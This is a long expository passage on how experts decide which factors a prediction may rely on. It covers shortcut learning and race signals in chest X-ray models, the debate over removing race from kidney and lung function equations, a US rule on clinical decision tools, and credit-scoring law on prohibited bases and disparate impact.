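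The difference matters once a developer turns the boxes into a mask. At an overlap of 0.43, the area that either doctor marked is 2.3 times as large as the area that both marked. The developer has to decide whether the model may use the larger area or only the smaller one. The earlier experiments with damaged masks favour the larger area.

The doctors also disagreed about change. They chose the same one of five categories in 55% of the 305 cases where each gave a single answer (kappa 0.34). Most disagreements (78%) were between "stable" and some kind of change. One doctor saw improvement and the other deterioration in only 11 cases. So they mostly saw the same trend but had different thresholds for calling it a change.

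Even imprecise regions may be useful in training. Sharma and colleagues trained one model on the radiologists' words alone and another on the words and the traced coordinates. On 600 X-rays from other hospitals, the first model was 52% accurate and the second 63%. Yet the second model's heat maps resembled the radiologists' traces no better than the first's, and the average correlation fell from 0.08 to about zero. The reverse happened in the clothing experiments, where penalties changed the heat map much more than the model.

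### The patient's history as a reason

A radiologist can also rely on facts outside the image. The hospital reports included some context, such as symptoms, medical history or earlier scans, for 82% of the images. When context was available, readers referred to it in 55% of their recordings, and those recordings matched the hospital's findings 4.5 percentage points more often. Because the images might have differed in difficulty, Sharma and colleagues also compared readers of the same image. For 25,666 images, at least one reader had referred to the context and at least one had not. Using the context improved the match in 29.4% of these images, worsened it in 26.7% and made no difference in 43.9%, for an average gain of only 1.38 points.

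Even this small gain may not show that the history helped anyone read the image. Accuracy was measured against a single report, whose author probably knew the history too. Readers who mentioned the history may also have taken it from the side panel, where they could see the report's conclusions. In the simpler comparison, which did not match readers by image, context was associated with a gain of 16 points for pneumothorax and a loss of 0.8 for pleural effusion. Sharma and colleagues point out that in the cases where context helped most, the request for a scan often names or strongly implies the diagnosis.

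A patient's history can be a valid reason for a diagnosis but a bad basis for a radiologist's report, because the doctor who reads the report may count the history again. Suppose the history raises the probability of a disease from 10% to 50%, which multiplies the odds by 9, and a shadow on the X-ray multiplies the odds by another 4. The correct probability is then 80%. If the radiologist reports 80% and the doctor assumes it is based on the image alone, the doctor will multiply the odds by 9 again and arrive at 97%. The same error can happen with a model's output, so whether the model should use the history depends partly on who will read that output.

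### Chest drains and hospital markings

Radiologists would agree that models should not use some of the signals they do. Doctors commonly treat a pneumothorax with a chest drain, a tube that shows clearly on an X-ray. A classifier can therefore learn to detect the treatment instead of the disease, as *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) explains. *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP* (2026) cites the best-known measurement, which Oakden-Rayner and colleagues published in 2020. Their model had an AUROC of 0.94 on images with drains and 0.77 on images without. (AUROC is the probability that a model gives a higher score to a random patient with the disease than to a random patient without it, so 0.5 is chance.) The model therefore did worse on the patients who had not yet been treated and most needed a diagnosis.

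Unlike the agar under the sugar beet leaves, a chest drain is linked to pneumothorax in any hospital, so someone searching an archive for past cases could reasonably use it. It is a shortcut only when the model is meant to find untreated pneumothorax.

Researchers are still working on this shortcut, partly because the public collection CheXpert does not record which patients had drains. *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation* (2026) trained a separate drain detector, discarded its uncertain predictions and built training sets in which 75% of the pneumothorax cases had a drain. It balanced the test sets so that a drain no longer predicted pneumothorax. The *Shaping & Monitoring* experiment uses an extreme version, in which every training image with a pneumothorax has a drain and no other image does. An AI agent then has to find the shortcut without anyone defining it in advance. This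 addresses a limit of expert feedback, since experts can only reject a signal that somebody has noticed.

Hospital markings are a similar problem. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space* (Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues, 2025) lists text on the image, left and right markers, the hospital and the type of scanner among the shortcuts that earlier studies found. If one hospital treats sicker patients and uses a distinctive marker, a model can learn to predict disease from the marker. Developers can crop or cover a letter in the corner, but they can't do the same for a difference in contrast across the whole image, which radiologists may not even see.

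### Detecting race from X-rays

The most disputed invisible signal is race. In *Reading Race* (2021), Banerjee, Bhimireddy and colleagues trained models to predict patients' self-reported race, which radiologists cannot do from an X-ray. (A medical journal published the study in 2022 with Judy Gichoya as first author.) When the team trained a model on one hospital's chest X-rays and tested it on another's, the AUROC for identifying Black patients was between 0.96 and 0.98. They also took a model trained only to detect disease, froze its internal features and trained a new final layer to predict race from them. That layer reached an AUROC of 0.86, so the disease model's features contained information about race.

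The team tested several possible explanations, and none came close to accounting for the result. Body mass index alone gave an AUROC of 0.55, and the patients' diagnoses gave at most 0.61. Clipping the brightest pixels, to hide differences in bone density, left the model's AUROC at 0.94 or higher. When the team divided the images into nine squares, deleting any one square hardly affected the prediction, and the model did almost as well with a single square from the top row as with the whole image. So a radiologist has no region to mark as irrelevant, and the masks described at the start cannot remove the signal.

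Banerjee and colleagues warned that if a model misclassified every Black patient, radiologists looking at the same images would not be able to tell. Checking the model's answers one by one would not reveal the pattern, but someone with access to the patients' records could find it by comparing error rates across racial groups.

Newer work gives more weight to how hospitals take the X-rays. The 2021 team had doubted this explanation, partly because two of the collections came from places that imaged all patients the same way. But *The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness* (2026) cites later evidence that the view (the position from which staff took the X-ray) contributes a great deal. It also cites a study that identified race using only the number of pixels at each shade of grey. For *RadDiff* (2026), researchers trained a race classifier on 15,000 X-rays,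 with equal numbers of White, Black and Asian patients, and described the differences between the groups' images in words. They attribute most of the classifier's success to non-biological causes. If they are right, more uniform imaging would remove part of the signal without any change to the models.

None of this shows that a disease model bases its diagnoses on race, because a model can contain information that it does not use. Tests that distinguish containing information from using it are part of auditing trained models.

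### The argument for removing demographic information

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *The Limits of Fair Medical Imaging AI In The Wild*, make the main empirical case for removing demographic information from models. They trained 3,456 chest X-ray models and measured how well a simple classifier could predict age, sex and race from each model's internal features. They also measured underdiagnosis, where a model calls a sick patient healthy or misses a disease. Among models with ordinary training, those whose features revealed more about patients' demographics tended to have larger underdiagnosis gaps between groups. The correlation was 0.82 for age in recognising healthy X-rays and 0.71 for race in detecting pleural effusion. These correlations do not prove that the demographic information caused the gaps, because the same training settings could have increased both.

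Adversarial training is one way to remove the information. A second network learns to predict the patient's group from the first network's features, while the first learns to diagnose disease and make the second fail. The first network therefore gradually discards whatever reveals the group. Yang and colleagues found that this and other corrections could close most of the gap at the original hospital with little loss of AUROC.

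Their most important result is that a model that was fair at the hospital where the team trained it was often unfair at other hospitals. In 5 of 16 combinations of disease and demographic group, models with smaller fairness gaps at the original hospital tended to have larger gaps elsewhere. The team then compared rules for choosing a model using only data from the original hospital. Across 42 tests on outside data, choosing the model whose features contained the least demographic information gave smaller gaps, on average, than choosing the model with the smallest gap at the original hospital.

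Removal had drawbacks, however. Fairer models tended to be less evenly calibrated, meaning a predicted risk of 20% corresponded to different true risks in different groups. They also did worse on some other measures of accuracy. Yang and colleagues accept that a model should use a characteristic that affects the disease, as sex does in breast cancer. They think the people who deploy a model should decide whether race may stand in for indirect causes such as poverty.

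### The argument against removal

*Are demographically invariant models and representations in medical imaging fair?* (Petersen, Ferrante and colleagues, 2023) concludes that they are not. If a model's features reveal nothing about a patient's group, the distribution of those features must be the same in every group. The model's predictions depend only on the features, so it must diagnose disease equally often in every group, even when the disease is more common in one.

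Suppose that 30% of one group and 10% of another have a disease. A model that flags 20% of each group will miss at least 10% of the first group's members and raise false alarms for at least 10% of the second. Changing the share it flags only moves errors from one group to the other, because the two error rates always add up to at least 20%, the difference in prevalence.

A weaker requirement avoids this problem by allowing the features to differ between groups overall, as long as they have the same distribution among the sick patients of each group and among the healthy ones. But the same score can then indicate a different chance of illness in each group. If a model flags 80% of sick patients and 20% of healthy ones in every group, a flagged patient has a 63% chance of being ill in the group with 30% prevalence and a 31% chance in the group with 10%.

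The weaker requirement also does not account for differences among sick patients. One group may reach hospital later and have more advanced disease, or have more tissue that obscures the lungs and makes the diagnosis less certain. To make the two groups' features match, the model has to represent an advanced case in one group like a milder case in the other, and it may need to detect a patient's group to do this. Petersen and colleagues point out that this can amount to disparate treatment, because the model treats patients with similar bodies differently according to their group.

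A third option is to require that a prediction stay the same if only the patient's sex or race were different. It is hard to decide what "only" covers, because sex affects organ size, torso shape, the amount of breast tissue and how some diseases appear. Experts would have to say which of these differences a model may respond to, and they could easily disagree. In 2023 Petersen and colleagues knew of no work in medical imaging that had built a model to ignore some of these differences and respond to others.

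They even see a possible benefit in letting a model learn such information for itself. The model might pick up the physical differences that matter for the disease instead of sorting patients into a few social categories, and this could help patients of mixed race. They call this view highly idealized.

### How far the two arguments conflict

Petersen and colleagues' proofs concern the complete removal of demographic information, whereas Yang and colleagues mostly compared models that contained more or less of it. Reducing the information may help even if eliminating it does harm, and Petersen and colleagues accept that milder methods may be useful. In practice, the two groups disagree about what developers should aim for. Petersen and colleagues would measure a model's errors for each demographic group and address them directly, for example by collecting more data on the group that fares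 worse. Yang and colleagues' results show a weakness in that plan, since gaps between groups that are small at one hospital may not be small at another.

The disagreement also depends on whether a recorded difference in disease rates between groups is real. If doctors have missed a disease more often in Black patients, the labels will show too low a prevalence in that group, and a model that reproduces the difference will repeat the doctors' mistakes. If the difference is real, a model that erases it will make new mistakes. Experts cannot settle this from the X-rays and labels alone, because the labels may be wrong.

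A recent experiment gives some support to partial removal, more clearly for age than for race. In *Demographic Encoding is Not Exposure*, Askari and Golnari (2026) trained small classifiers to detect disease using features from two image models, BiomedCLIP and RAD-DINO. They then repeated this after altering the features so that linear classifiers could no longer recover much information about age, sex or race.

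| Patients compared | BiomedCLIP, before and after | RAD-DINO, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Under 40 with 60 to 80 | 16.7 → 5.4 | 13.6 → 10.1 |
| 40 to 60 with 60 to 80 | 8.6 → 3.5 | 6.9 → 5.1 |
| Black with White | 9.5 → 4.4 | 10.6 → 9.6 |

*How much more often the model called sick patients in the first group healthy, in percentage points, before and after removal.*

The removal lowered AUROC by only 0.01 to 0.02. The age gaps shrank with both models. The Black–White gap barely moved with RAD-DINO, and its drop with BiomedCLIP was too uncertain to count as an effect. Before the removal, BiomedCLIP missed illness slightly less often in patients over 80 than in those aged 60 to 80, and afterwards slightly more often.

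Removal was also incomplete. A more flexible classifier could still identify sex from the altered RAD-DINO features almost perfectly, and race better than chance. So the experiment does not test the complete removal that Petersen and colleagues criticise. Askari and Golnari also used the test patients' own data to work out how to alter the features, which a hospital could not do for future patients.

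The age result shows why experts might disagree about a successful correction. Young people are ill less often, so a model that can detect age has a good statistical reason to lean towards "healthy" for young patients. This can improve its overall accuracy while making it miss more of the young patients who are ill. Experts who accept age as a valid reason may still think it wrong to impose those extra errors on young patients.

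Another 2026 study, *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models*, analyzes 117 chest X-ray models and traces the differences to the last step of the diagnosis, where the models apply one decision threshold to everybody. Suppose sick patients mostly score around 0.6 in one group and around 0.4 in another, while healthy patients in both groups score lower still. The model could separate sick from healthy equally well within each group, but a cut-off of 0.5 would find most of the sick patients in the first group and miss most of those in the second. Separate cut-offs would correct this without erasing anything from the model, but somebody would have to enter each patient's race, a step that has divided doctors over kidney and lung tests.

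## Kidney and lung tests: whether race may be a factor

For about two decades, American laboratories reported two results for the same kidney test, one for African American patients and one for everybody else. The equation fits on one line, so doctors could see that race affected the result, and by exactly how much, without using heat maps. They disagreed about whether race belonged in the equation. Lung specialists had the same disagreement about their own equations. Professional societies in both fields eventually recommended removing race, though their evidence differed.

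### How laboratories estimate kidney function

The standard measure of kidney function is the glomerular filtration rate (GFR), the volume of blood plasma that the kidneys filter each minute, in millilitres, scaled to a standard body size. *Retaining Race in Chronic Kidney Disease Diagnosis and Treatment* (Williams, 2023) lists the thresholds in international guidelines. Doctors investigate and treat chronic kidney disease below a GFR of 60, refer the patient to a specialist below 30, and can put the patient on the transplant waiting list at 20.

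Measuring GFR directly requires an injected tracer and carefully timed blood and urine samples, so laboratories estimate it from creatinine, a waste product of muscle that the kidneys clear from the blood. A high creatinine level may mean that the kidneys are failing, but it can also come from large muscles, a high-protein diet or certain drugs, as Mohottige, Olabisi and Boulware (2023) explain in *Use of Race in Kidney Function Estimation*.

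Researchers built the estimating equations by regression, using data from people whose GFR they had measured with a tracer. Black participants had a higher measured GFR, on average, than other participants with the same creatinine, age and sex, so the equations multiplied a Black patient's result by a constant, the race coefficient. This coefficient raised reported kidney function by 21.2% in the 1999 MDRD equation and by 15.9% in the 2009 CKD-EPI equation.

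In 2021 a US task force recommended a replacement without race, whose constants appear in *Role of Estimated Glomerular Filtration Rate in Clinical Research*. For a man whose creatinine, c, is above 0.9 milligrams per decilitre, the two CKD-EPI equations are

2009: GFR = 141 × (c/0.9)^−1.209 × 0.993^age × 1.159 if he is Black

2021: GFR = 142 × (c/0.9)^−1.200 × 0.9938^age

For a Black man aged 60 with a creatinine of 3.5, the 2009 equation gives 17.9 (141 × 0.194 × 0.656) before the race coefficient and 20.8 after it, so he narrowly fails to qualify for the waiting list. The 2021 equation gives 19.2 (142 × 0.196 × 0.689), so he qualifies.

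| Creatinine, man aged 60 | 2009, Black | 2009, not Black | 2021, everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 | 20.8 | 17.9 | 19.2 |
| 3.3 | 22.3 | 19.2 | 20.6 |

*Estimated GFR under the two equations. The transplant threshold is 20.*

The estimate for a white man with a creatinine of 3.3 moves the other way, from 19.2 to 20.6, and he no longer qualifies. This happens because the 2021 equation's developers refitted the regression without race as a variable, rather than just deleting the race coefficient from the old equation. The new curve runs between the two old ones, so it lowers the estimates for Black patients and raises everyone else's.

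### Whether race is a valid reason

The two sides agree on more of the facts than their tone suggests. In the task force's interim report, *Reassessing the Inclusion of Race in Diagnosing Kidney Diseases*, Delgado, Baweja and colleagues (2021) accept that African Americans have higher creatinine than white Americans with the same measured GFR, and add that nobody understands why.

Williams, who would keep race in the equations, thinks Black patients have higher creatinine on average mainly because they have more muscle. He cites a national survey in which Black Americans had 11% more muscle on average, and a French study in which muscle area, measured by a scan, explained almost all of the difference in creatinine between Black and white patients. He also points to genetic ancestry, citing a study in which creatinine rose by about 1% for every additional 10% of African ancestry. The ancestry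 result is weaker support than it looks, because higher creatinine can also mean worse kidneys, and Delgado and colleagues note that no study had compared ancestry with measured GFR.

Mohottige and colleagues reply that the developers of the 1999 equation cited muscle studies that used convenience samples and unvalidated measurements. They also object to how the developers recorded race. Study staff assigned it by skin colour, and the analysis counted 87 Hispanic, 17 Asian and 23 "other" participants as white. Williams answers that the coefficient never depended on the muscle theory, because the developers estimated it directly from measured GFR. He is right about that, but a correlation is more likely to fail in a new population when no one can explain it.

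*Systematic review of international studies evaluating MDRD and CKD-EPI estimated glomerular filtration* (Umeukeje, Koonce and colleagues, 2022) found 12 studies that had checked the equations, with and without the race coefficient, against measured GFR in Black adults. Most found that removing the coefficient improved the estimates. However, six of the 12 studies came from Africa and only three from the United States, and the results differed greatly by location.

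| Black adults studied | Error with the coefficient | Error without it |
|---|---|---|
| United States, ten studies pooled | 0 | −4.0 |
| United States, HIV-negative | +5.1 | −8.2 |
| DR Congo and Ivory Coast | +13.3 | 0 |
| One British hospital | +20.0 | +7.0 |

*Estimated minus measured GFR for the 2009 equation, as a mean or median.*

Counting studies therefore gives the wrong answer for an American laboratory. The pooled American data, with 2,601 Black participants, favour the coefficient, while the African and British data show that it does not apply to Black people in general. Williams explains the African results by noting that Black Americans weigh more, with an average of 58.6 kg of fat-free mass compared with 47.5 kg in Ghana. This explanation supports using the coefficient in the United States, but implies that race matters only as a stand-in for body composition. An American doctor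 whose patient has just arrived from Kinshasa would do better to ignore the coefficient.

The cause itself would be a better reason than race, but Delgado and colleagues report that adding height and weight did not improve the estimates, and that clinics had no standard way to measure body composition. The practical alternative is another blood marker, cystatin C. An equation based on it alone has never used race, and 86.9% of its estimates fell within 30% of measured GFR, compared with 87.2% for the 2009 creatinine equation with race. In 2020 Medicare paid $18.52 for a cystatin C test and $5.12 for a creatinine test. The United States does more than 250 million creatinine tests a year, so replacing them all at those prices would have cost over $3 billion more.

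### Two ideas of equal treatment

Critics of the coefficient think two patients of the same age and sex with the same creatinine level should get the same estimate, but Williams thinks two patients with the same actual kidney function should get the same treatment. If average GFR differs between the groups at a given creatinine level, no equation based on creatinine, age and sex can satisfy both requirements. The proofs by Petersen and colleagues about chest X-rays depend on a similar conflict.

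The critics also consider who the errors harm. African Americans develop kidney failure at nearly three times the rate of white Americans, see specialists later and are less likely to reach the transplant list, so a coefficient that makes their kidneys look healthier can delay care for the people who most need it. Delgado and colleagues add that nobody had conclusively traced these disparities to the coefficient. An estimate that is too low can also do harm, by leading a doctor to withdraw a useful drug such as metformin or to turn away a relative who wants to donate a kidney.

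The 2021 equation still includes age and sex, and Williams sees no statistical grounds for keeping them while dropping race. Umeukeje and colleagues reply that age and sex are biological variables and race is a sociopolitical one. Williams is right about the statistics, because a regression works the same way whatever its variables mean. But someone who considers race an impermissible reason is making a claim about what doctors should do with a category that medicine once used to rank people, and a regression can't refute that claim.

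### Transplant eligibility with and without the coefficient

Zelnick, Leca and colleagues (2021), in *Association of the Estimated Glomerular Filtration Rate With vs Without a Coefficient*, estimated how long the coefficient might delay eligibility for a transplant. They used records of 1,658 Black adults with chronic kidney disease, followed for about ten years on average. For the 311 participants with a measured GFR between 15 and 45, they compared the estimates with the measurements. The coefficient raised the estimates by 4.8 units on average, from 1.7 units too low to 3.1 too high.

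They then calculated when each participant's estimate would first have fallen below 20. The median time was 13.9 years with the coefficient and 12.0 without it. By the end of follow-up, 462 of 1,616 participants had crossed the threshold with the coefficient and 589 without it.

These results support removing the coefficient near the transplant threshold but not everywhere. Among people with a measured GFR of 20 to 25, the estimate was 5.1 units too high with the coefficient and 1.3 too high without it. Between 40 and 45, it was almost exactly right with the coefficient and 5.9 too low without it. Part of this pattern would appear with any imperfect test, because estimates for a group chosen for its low measured values tend to be closer to the whole cohort's average, and so higher than the measurements.

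The 1.9-year figure also overstates what the 2021 reform could achieve, because Zelnick and colleagues removed the race coefficient without refitting the equation. For the man in the example, removing it lowers the estimate by 2.8 units, while the refitted equation lowers it by only 1.6. Estimating kidney function from cystatin C, without using race, would not have made patients eligible earlier. With that marker, 448 participants crossed the threshold, slightly fewer than with the race coefficient, although its estimates were also too high, by 5.6 units.

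### The case that removal misclassifies patients

Williams's main evidence against the 2021 equation is its average error. The 2009 equation overestimated GFR by 3.7 units in Black patients and by 0.5 in others. The 2021 equation underestimates it by 3.6 in Black patients and overestimates it by 3.9 in others, which widens the gap between the two groups' errors from 3.2 units to 7.5.

Williams cites a projection that 434,000 Black adults would gain a diagnosis of chronic kidney disease and 584,000 would move to a more severe stage. Among other adults, 5.51 million would lose the diagnosis and 4.59 million would move to a milder stage. *Comparison of three creatinine-based equations to predict adverse outcome in a cardiovascular high-risk cohort* cites a fall in the number of Americans with the disease from 29.6 to 26.9 million, about half the net decrease in the projection Williams cites.

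Williams would fit separate equations for Black and non-Black patients, which would minimise the average error in each group. This is the best approach if the aim is accuracy within the American population and creatinine is the only marker available. It would not satisfy someone who objects to sorting patients by race, or who would rather diagnose kidney disease too early than too late in the group that suffers most from it.

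### How the task force decided

The National Kidney Foundation and the American Society of Nephrology announced the task force in July 2020. Its 14 members began meeting that August, according to Healio's *After NKF/ASN task force report, CMS takes on equity issues* (2021). They included kidney specialists, a laboratory scientist, a pharmacist, an epidemiologist and patients. At the first meeting they told one another which position they leaned towards. They agreed to keep their discussions confidential, to stay off social media, and to work towards agreement where they differed.

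The members heard testimony from experts on kidney measurement, genetics, racism, body composition and laboratory practice, and held three public forums in January 2021. They then recorded their conclusions in 30 numbered entries, marking each statement as evidence (E) or value (V). For example, they marked as evidence the statement that African Americans have higher creatinine at the same measured GFR, and as a value the statement that equations should not be more biased or less accurate for one race than another.

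Few expert panels separate evidence from values so openly, though some of the labels are odd. The panel labels as V (value) the prediction that wider use of cystatin C could lower its price and the observation that no measure of body composition is standard in clinics. It labels as E (evidence) the statement that race is a social and not a biological construct, although that is partly a decision about how to use the word "race".

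The interim report listed 26 possible approaches. One kept the existing equations, another gave everybody the non-Black value, and a third gave everybody the Black value. A fourth relabelled the two results as "high muscle mass" and "low muscle mass", which at least one American institution had already tried. Others used cystatin C, newer markers or equations that nobody had yet developed, including a refit without race.

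The task force narrowed the 26 to five by consensus and compared those on six criteria:

- availability and standardisation of the laboratory test
- ease of implementation
- diversity of the people whose data went into the equation
- performance against measured GFR
- consequences for care, population statistics and research
- patient-centredness

In September 2021 it recommended that every US laboratory immediately adopt the creatinine equation refitted without race. It also called for much wider use of cystatin C, especially to confirm a doubtful result, and for research on new markers.

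### What the procedure settled

The task force gave laboratories a single equation after hospitals had begun to make their own choices. Laboratories adopted it quickly, with about 30% using it in 2022 and 66% in 2023. The task force also recorded what researchers knew and did not know about creatinine. Williams complains that it removed race without examining the arguments against doing so, but the interim report contains much of his evidence, including the link with ancestry.

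The comparison of methods addressed which race-free equation to use, not whether race was permissible. *Removing Race from Estimates of Kidney Function* (National Kidney Foundation, 2021) records that the two societies had declared in March 2021, six months before the final report, that equations should not include race modifiers. The original charge had been to examine the inclusion of race, but by August the American Society of Nephrology (2021) was describing it as a charge "to find a race-free approach".

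The chosen equation also did not do best on equal accuracy, which the task force itself valued. The interim report had described the old equations as no more biased for one group than for the other. Williams's figures do show a gap under the 2009 equation, but the refit more than doubled it. The recommendation can still be reasonable, because performance was one of six criteria and the members could accept some error to get a single race-free test available everywhere. But this was a judgment about which errors matter most, and people can reject it while accepting all the same measurements.

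According to *CYSTATIN C*, a review of kidney markers in diabetes, the federation of European laboratories kept the 2009 equation but reports only the non-Black value, because relatively few Europeans are Black. This also removes race from the report, but it preserves accuracy for the majority and leaves a larger error for Black patients, whereas the American refit spreads the error over both groups.

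Since the task force's deliberations were confidential and aimed at agreement, outsiders cannot tell whether any member had doubts. Panels that want a record of dissent often use the Delphi method, which researchers at the RAND Corporation developed in the 1950s. Panellists answer a questionnaire separately and anonymously. A coordinator sends everyone a summary of the answers and reasons, and the panellists answer again. The rounds end when opinions stop changing or when agreement passes a threshold, often 70% or 80%, which the organisers should fix in advance. In the related RAND/UCLA method, nine experts typically rate each option from 1 to 9, meet to discuss it and then rate it again. The panel counts as divided if at least three ratings fall between 1 and 3 and at least three between 7 and 9.

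Anonymity makes it harder for a senior member to sway the others, although panellists may still move towards the majority view just to finish. For a dispute like this one, the organisers would need to ask about validity and permissibility separately, because the same person could rate "Race improves the estimate in American adults" and "laboratories should report results by race" very differently. If 80% of a panel rejects the second statement, the result reflects the values of the people the organisers invited, which is a good reason to choose them carefully and to include patients.

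### Lung tests: deciding what is normal

The validity question was harder for lung specialists. A spirometer directly measures how much air a patient can blow out. Doctors compare the result with an equation's predictions for healthy people of the same age, sex and height, and usually call it abnormal if it falls in the lowest 5% for that group. The Global Lung Function Initiative's 2012 equations also used race. Healthy Black participants had smaller lung volumes on average, so the equations set a lower normal range for Black patients.

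A tracer test can show which estimate of a patient's kidney function was more accurate, but no comparable test can show how large a patient's lungs should have been. If Black participants had smaller lungs because of poverty or polluted air, a race-specific range treats the damage as normal. But if the difference came from body proportions, a common range labels healthy people as ill.

In April 2023 the American Thoracic Society recommended a single race-neutral equation, GLI Global. Its developers used the same data as in 2012 but dropped race and gave more weight to underrepresented groups. *Global, Race-Neutral Reference Equations and Pulmonary Function Test Interpretation* (Moffett, Bowerman and colleagues, 2023) compares the 2012 equations with GLI Global in 8,431 patients at one medical centre. Switching to GLI Global raised the share of Black patients classified as having restriction,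 meaning abnormally small lungs, from 26.8% to 37.5%, and lowered the share of white patients from 22.6% to 18.0%. The apparent severity of disease rose in 23% of Black patients and fell in 19% of white patients.

Reclassification can make a patient eligible for treatment, a transplant or disability benefits, but it can also disqualify them from a job. Moffett and colleagues conclude that the old equations hid disease in Black patients, but reclassification alone cannot show which label was right. Diagnosing restriction also required a low total lung capacity, which they could assess only with a reference equation based on white people, so their race-neutral interpretation was not fully neutral.

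*Lung Function Trajectory Using Race-Specific vs Race-Neutral Global Lung Function Initiative Coefficients* (Vyas, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) followed patients over time for outside evidence of whether the Black patients newly classed as abnormal under the race-neutral equation were really ill. If they were, their lungs should have deteriorated faster than those of patients with normal results under both equations. The volume they could blow out in one second fell by 2.06% a year, compared with 1.59% in the consistently normal group and 1.89% in the consistently abnormal one. Their decline was faster than the normal group's, as expected, but only 110 patients had changed category on this measure and the differences could easily have been due to chance. The total volume they could blow out showed no such pattern. The test is a good one, but it needs many more Black patients than the 988 in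 this cohort.

The evidence for including race also has weaknesses. In *Examining discordance in spirometry reference equations*, Zavorsky, Elkinany and colleagues (2025) found that including race improved the prediction of lung volumes among patients with normal results, but only slightly, reducing the typical error from 0.36 litres to 0.33. They also reported that 45% of the Black patients whom the race-neutral equation flagged for airway obstruction were false positives. But they counted the race-specific reading as the correct one, so the 45% measures how often the two equations disagreed about these patients, not how often the race-neutral equation was wrong.

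Specialists' opinions have nevertheless changed fast. *Current Practices and Preferences Regarding Race and Spirometry Interpretation* (Brems, Balasubramanian and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of lung doctors in early 2024, in which 64% recommended race-neutral equations and 9% recommended only race-specific ones. In a 2021 survey, most clinicians had favoured race-specific equations. The 2024 survey received 66 replies to 231 invitations, and 95% of the respondents worked in academic centres. Doctors whose laboratory had already switched to race-neutral equations had five times the odds of supporting them, so some may have come to favour the equations they were already using. Only about half of the respondents correctly described how both kinds of equation would change the results of otherwise identical Black and white patients.

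Of the doctors surveyed, 48% named fairness as the greatest advantage of race-neutral equations, and 40% named more accurate classification. Their most common worry, at 25%, was misclassification. Counting only which equations doctors preferred would have grouped together those who think race is a poor predictor and those who think it is wrong to use. The transition to race-neutral equations is incomplete, as only about 30% of Department of Veterans Affairs laboratories had switched before the department paused the change.

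### The federal rule on decision tools

American law now requires hospitals to look for such factors themselves. The Department of Health and Human Services published the requirement in the Federal Register on 6 May 2024, as part of a rule under the Affordable Care Act. *Nondiscrimination in the use of patient care decision support tools*, section 92.210 of title 45 of the Code of Federal Regulations, bars covered health-care providers from using such tools to discriminate by race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability. Providers must make reasonable efforts to find tools that use any of these characteristics as an input, and then to reduce the risk of discrimination from each one.

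The law firm Crowell & Moring notes in *HHS Applies Discrimination Prohibitions to Use of Automated and Non-Automated Patient Care Decision Support Tools* that the rule covers not only artificial intelligence but even paper flowcharts for sorting emergency patients. The kidney equations clearly fall within it, including the 2021 version, which still uses age and sex. The rule does not simply ban race as an input, since its duty to reduce risk would make little sense if every use of a listed characteristic were already illegal. It leaves each hospital to judge whether a particular use discriminates. Even without race, an equation can make different errors in different groups, which raises the question of disparate impact, where a neutral practice burdens one group more than another.

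Providers had to comply by 1 May 2025. By then, changing policy priorities, a major reorganisation and the removal of online compliance guidance had made the department's enforcement plans unclear, according to the American College of Radiology's *Scope of Practice and Prior Authorization Bills Take Center Stage*. The section was still in the Code in February 2026. LeadingAge's *HHS no longer enforcing prohibition against gender identity discrimination* reports that in June 2026 the department announced it would not enforce parts of the 2024 rule that a federal court had struck down, but those parts concern gender identity. The duty to examine decision tools therefore appears to remain in force, but there is little sign of how strictly the department will apply it.

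## Credit scoring: which factors the law permits

American lenders have worked under rules about permissible reasons since the 1970s, whereas American hospitals have had to examine the inputs of their decision tools only since 2025. A credit score predicts whether a borrower will repay, and a lender can use its records of past loans to check whether almost any fact about an applicant helps with that prediction. Even if a fact is predictive, the lender may not be allowed to use it. Federal law lists characteristics that lenders may not consider, and from 1977 until July 2026, federal rules also limited the use of neutral factors that shut out one group more than another. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the agency in charge of the rules, has removed that limit, and civil rights groups are suing to restore it.

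### Prohibited bases and the exception for age

Congress passed the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) in 1974 to stop lenders from discriminating by sex or marital status. In 1976 it added race, colour, religion, national origin, age, income from public assistance, and the good-faith use of rights under consumer credit law. Regulation B, which implements the Act, uses the term "prohibited bases" for all of these.

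A credit-scoring system may not use a prohibited basis other than age as a variable, even if it predicts repayment. For example, a lender could not deduct points for divorce even if divorced applicants repaid less reliably than married ones. The lender may, however, ask about marital status to find out what it could recover if the borrower defaulted, so whether it may use a fact can depend on the purpose.

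Lenders may score age only if their system is "empirically derived" and "demonstrably and statistically sound". The official commentary, part of which appears in the CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), requires them to keep checking that the system still predicts risk, for example by comparing how many borrowers in each score band fall behind on payments. A lender without such a system may consider age only where it bears on a relevant element of creditworthiness, such as whether the applicant will retire before the loan ends.

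Even a sound system may not count age against an elderly applicant, defined in Regulation B as anyone aged 62 or over. For example, if a lender's records justify 10 points for applicants under 30, 20 for those aged 45 to 61 and 14 for those aged 62 or over, the lender may use the first two figures but must give the oldest group at least 20, the highest score given to any younger group. Nobody could derive this difference in treatment from repayment data. Williams saw no statistical grounds for keeping age in the kidney equation while dropping race, and he could say the same of credit scoring, where Congress based the rules on whom it wanted to protect.

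### Disparate treatment and disparate impact

Disparate treatment means treating an applicant differently on a prohibited basis. Scoring systems mostly avoid it by applying one formula to everybody, but it can still occur when staff have discretion. For example, a loan officer might approve white applicants who score just below the cut-off and refuse Black applicants with the same score. Using a separate cut-off for each racial group, which could have corrected the chest X-ray models, would also be disparate treatment in lending.

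Disparate impact concerns practices that treat everybody alike on paper. The idea comes from employment law. In *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971), the Supreme Court ruled against an employer whose diploma and test requirements excluded more Black workers and had no demonstrated connection with doing the job. The Federal Reserve Board, which then wrote the credit rules, added this "effects test" to Regulation B in 1977. It has three steps:

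1. The person challenging a practice shows that it burdens a protected group disproportionately.
2. The lender shows that the practice meets a legitimate business need.
3. The practice is still unlawful if the lender could reasonably meet that need as well by a method with a smaller disparity, known as a less discriminatory alternative.

The old commentary gave the example of a minimum income for an overdraft. The requirement might exclude more women and minority applicants, but a lender could probably keep it if income was demonstrably related to creditworthiness for that amount of credit.

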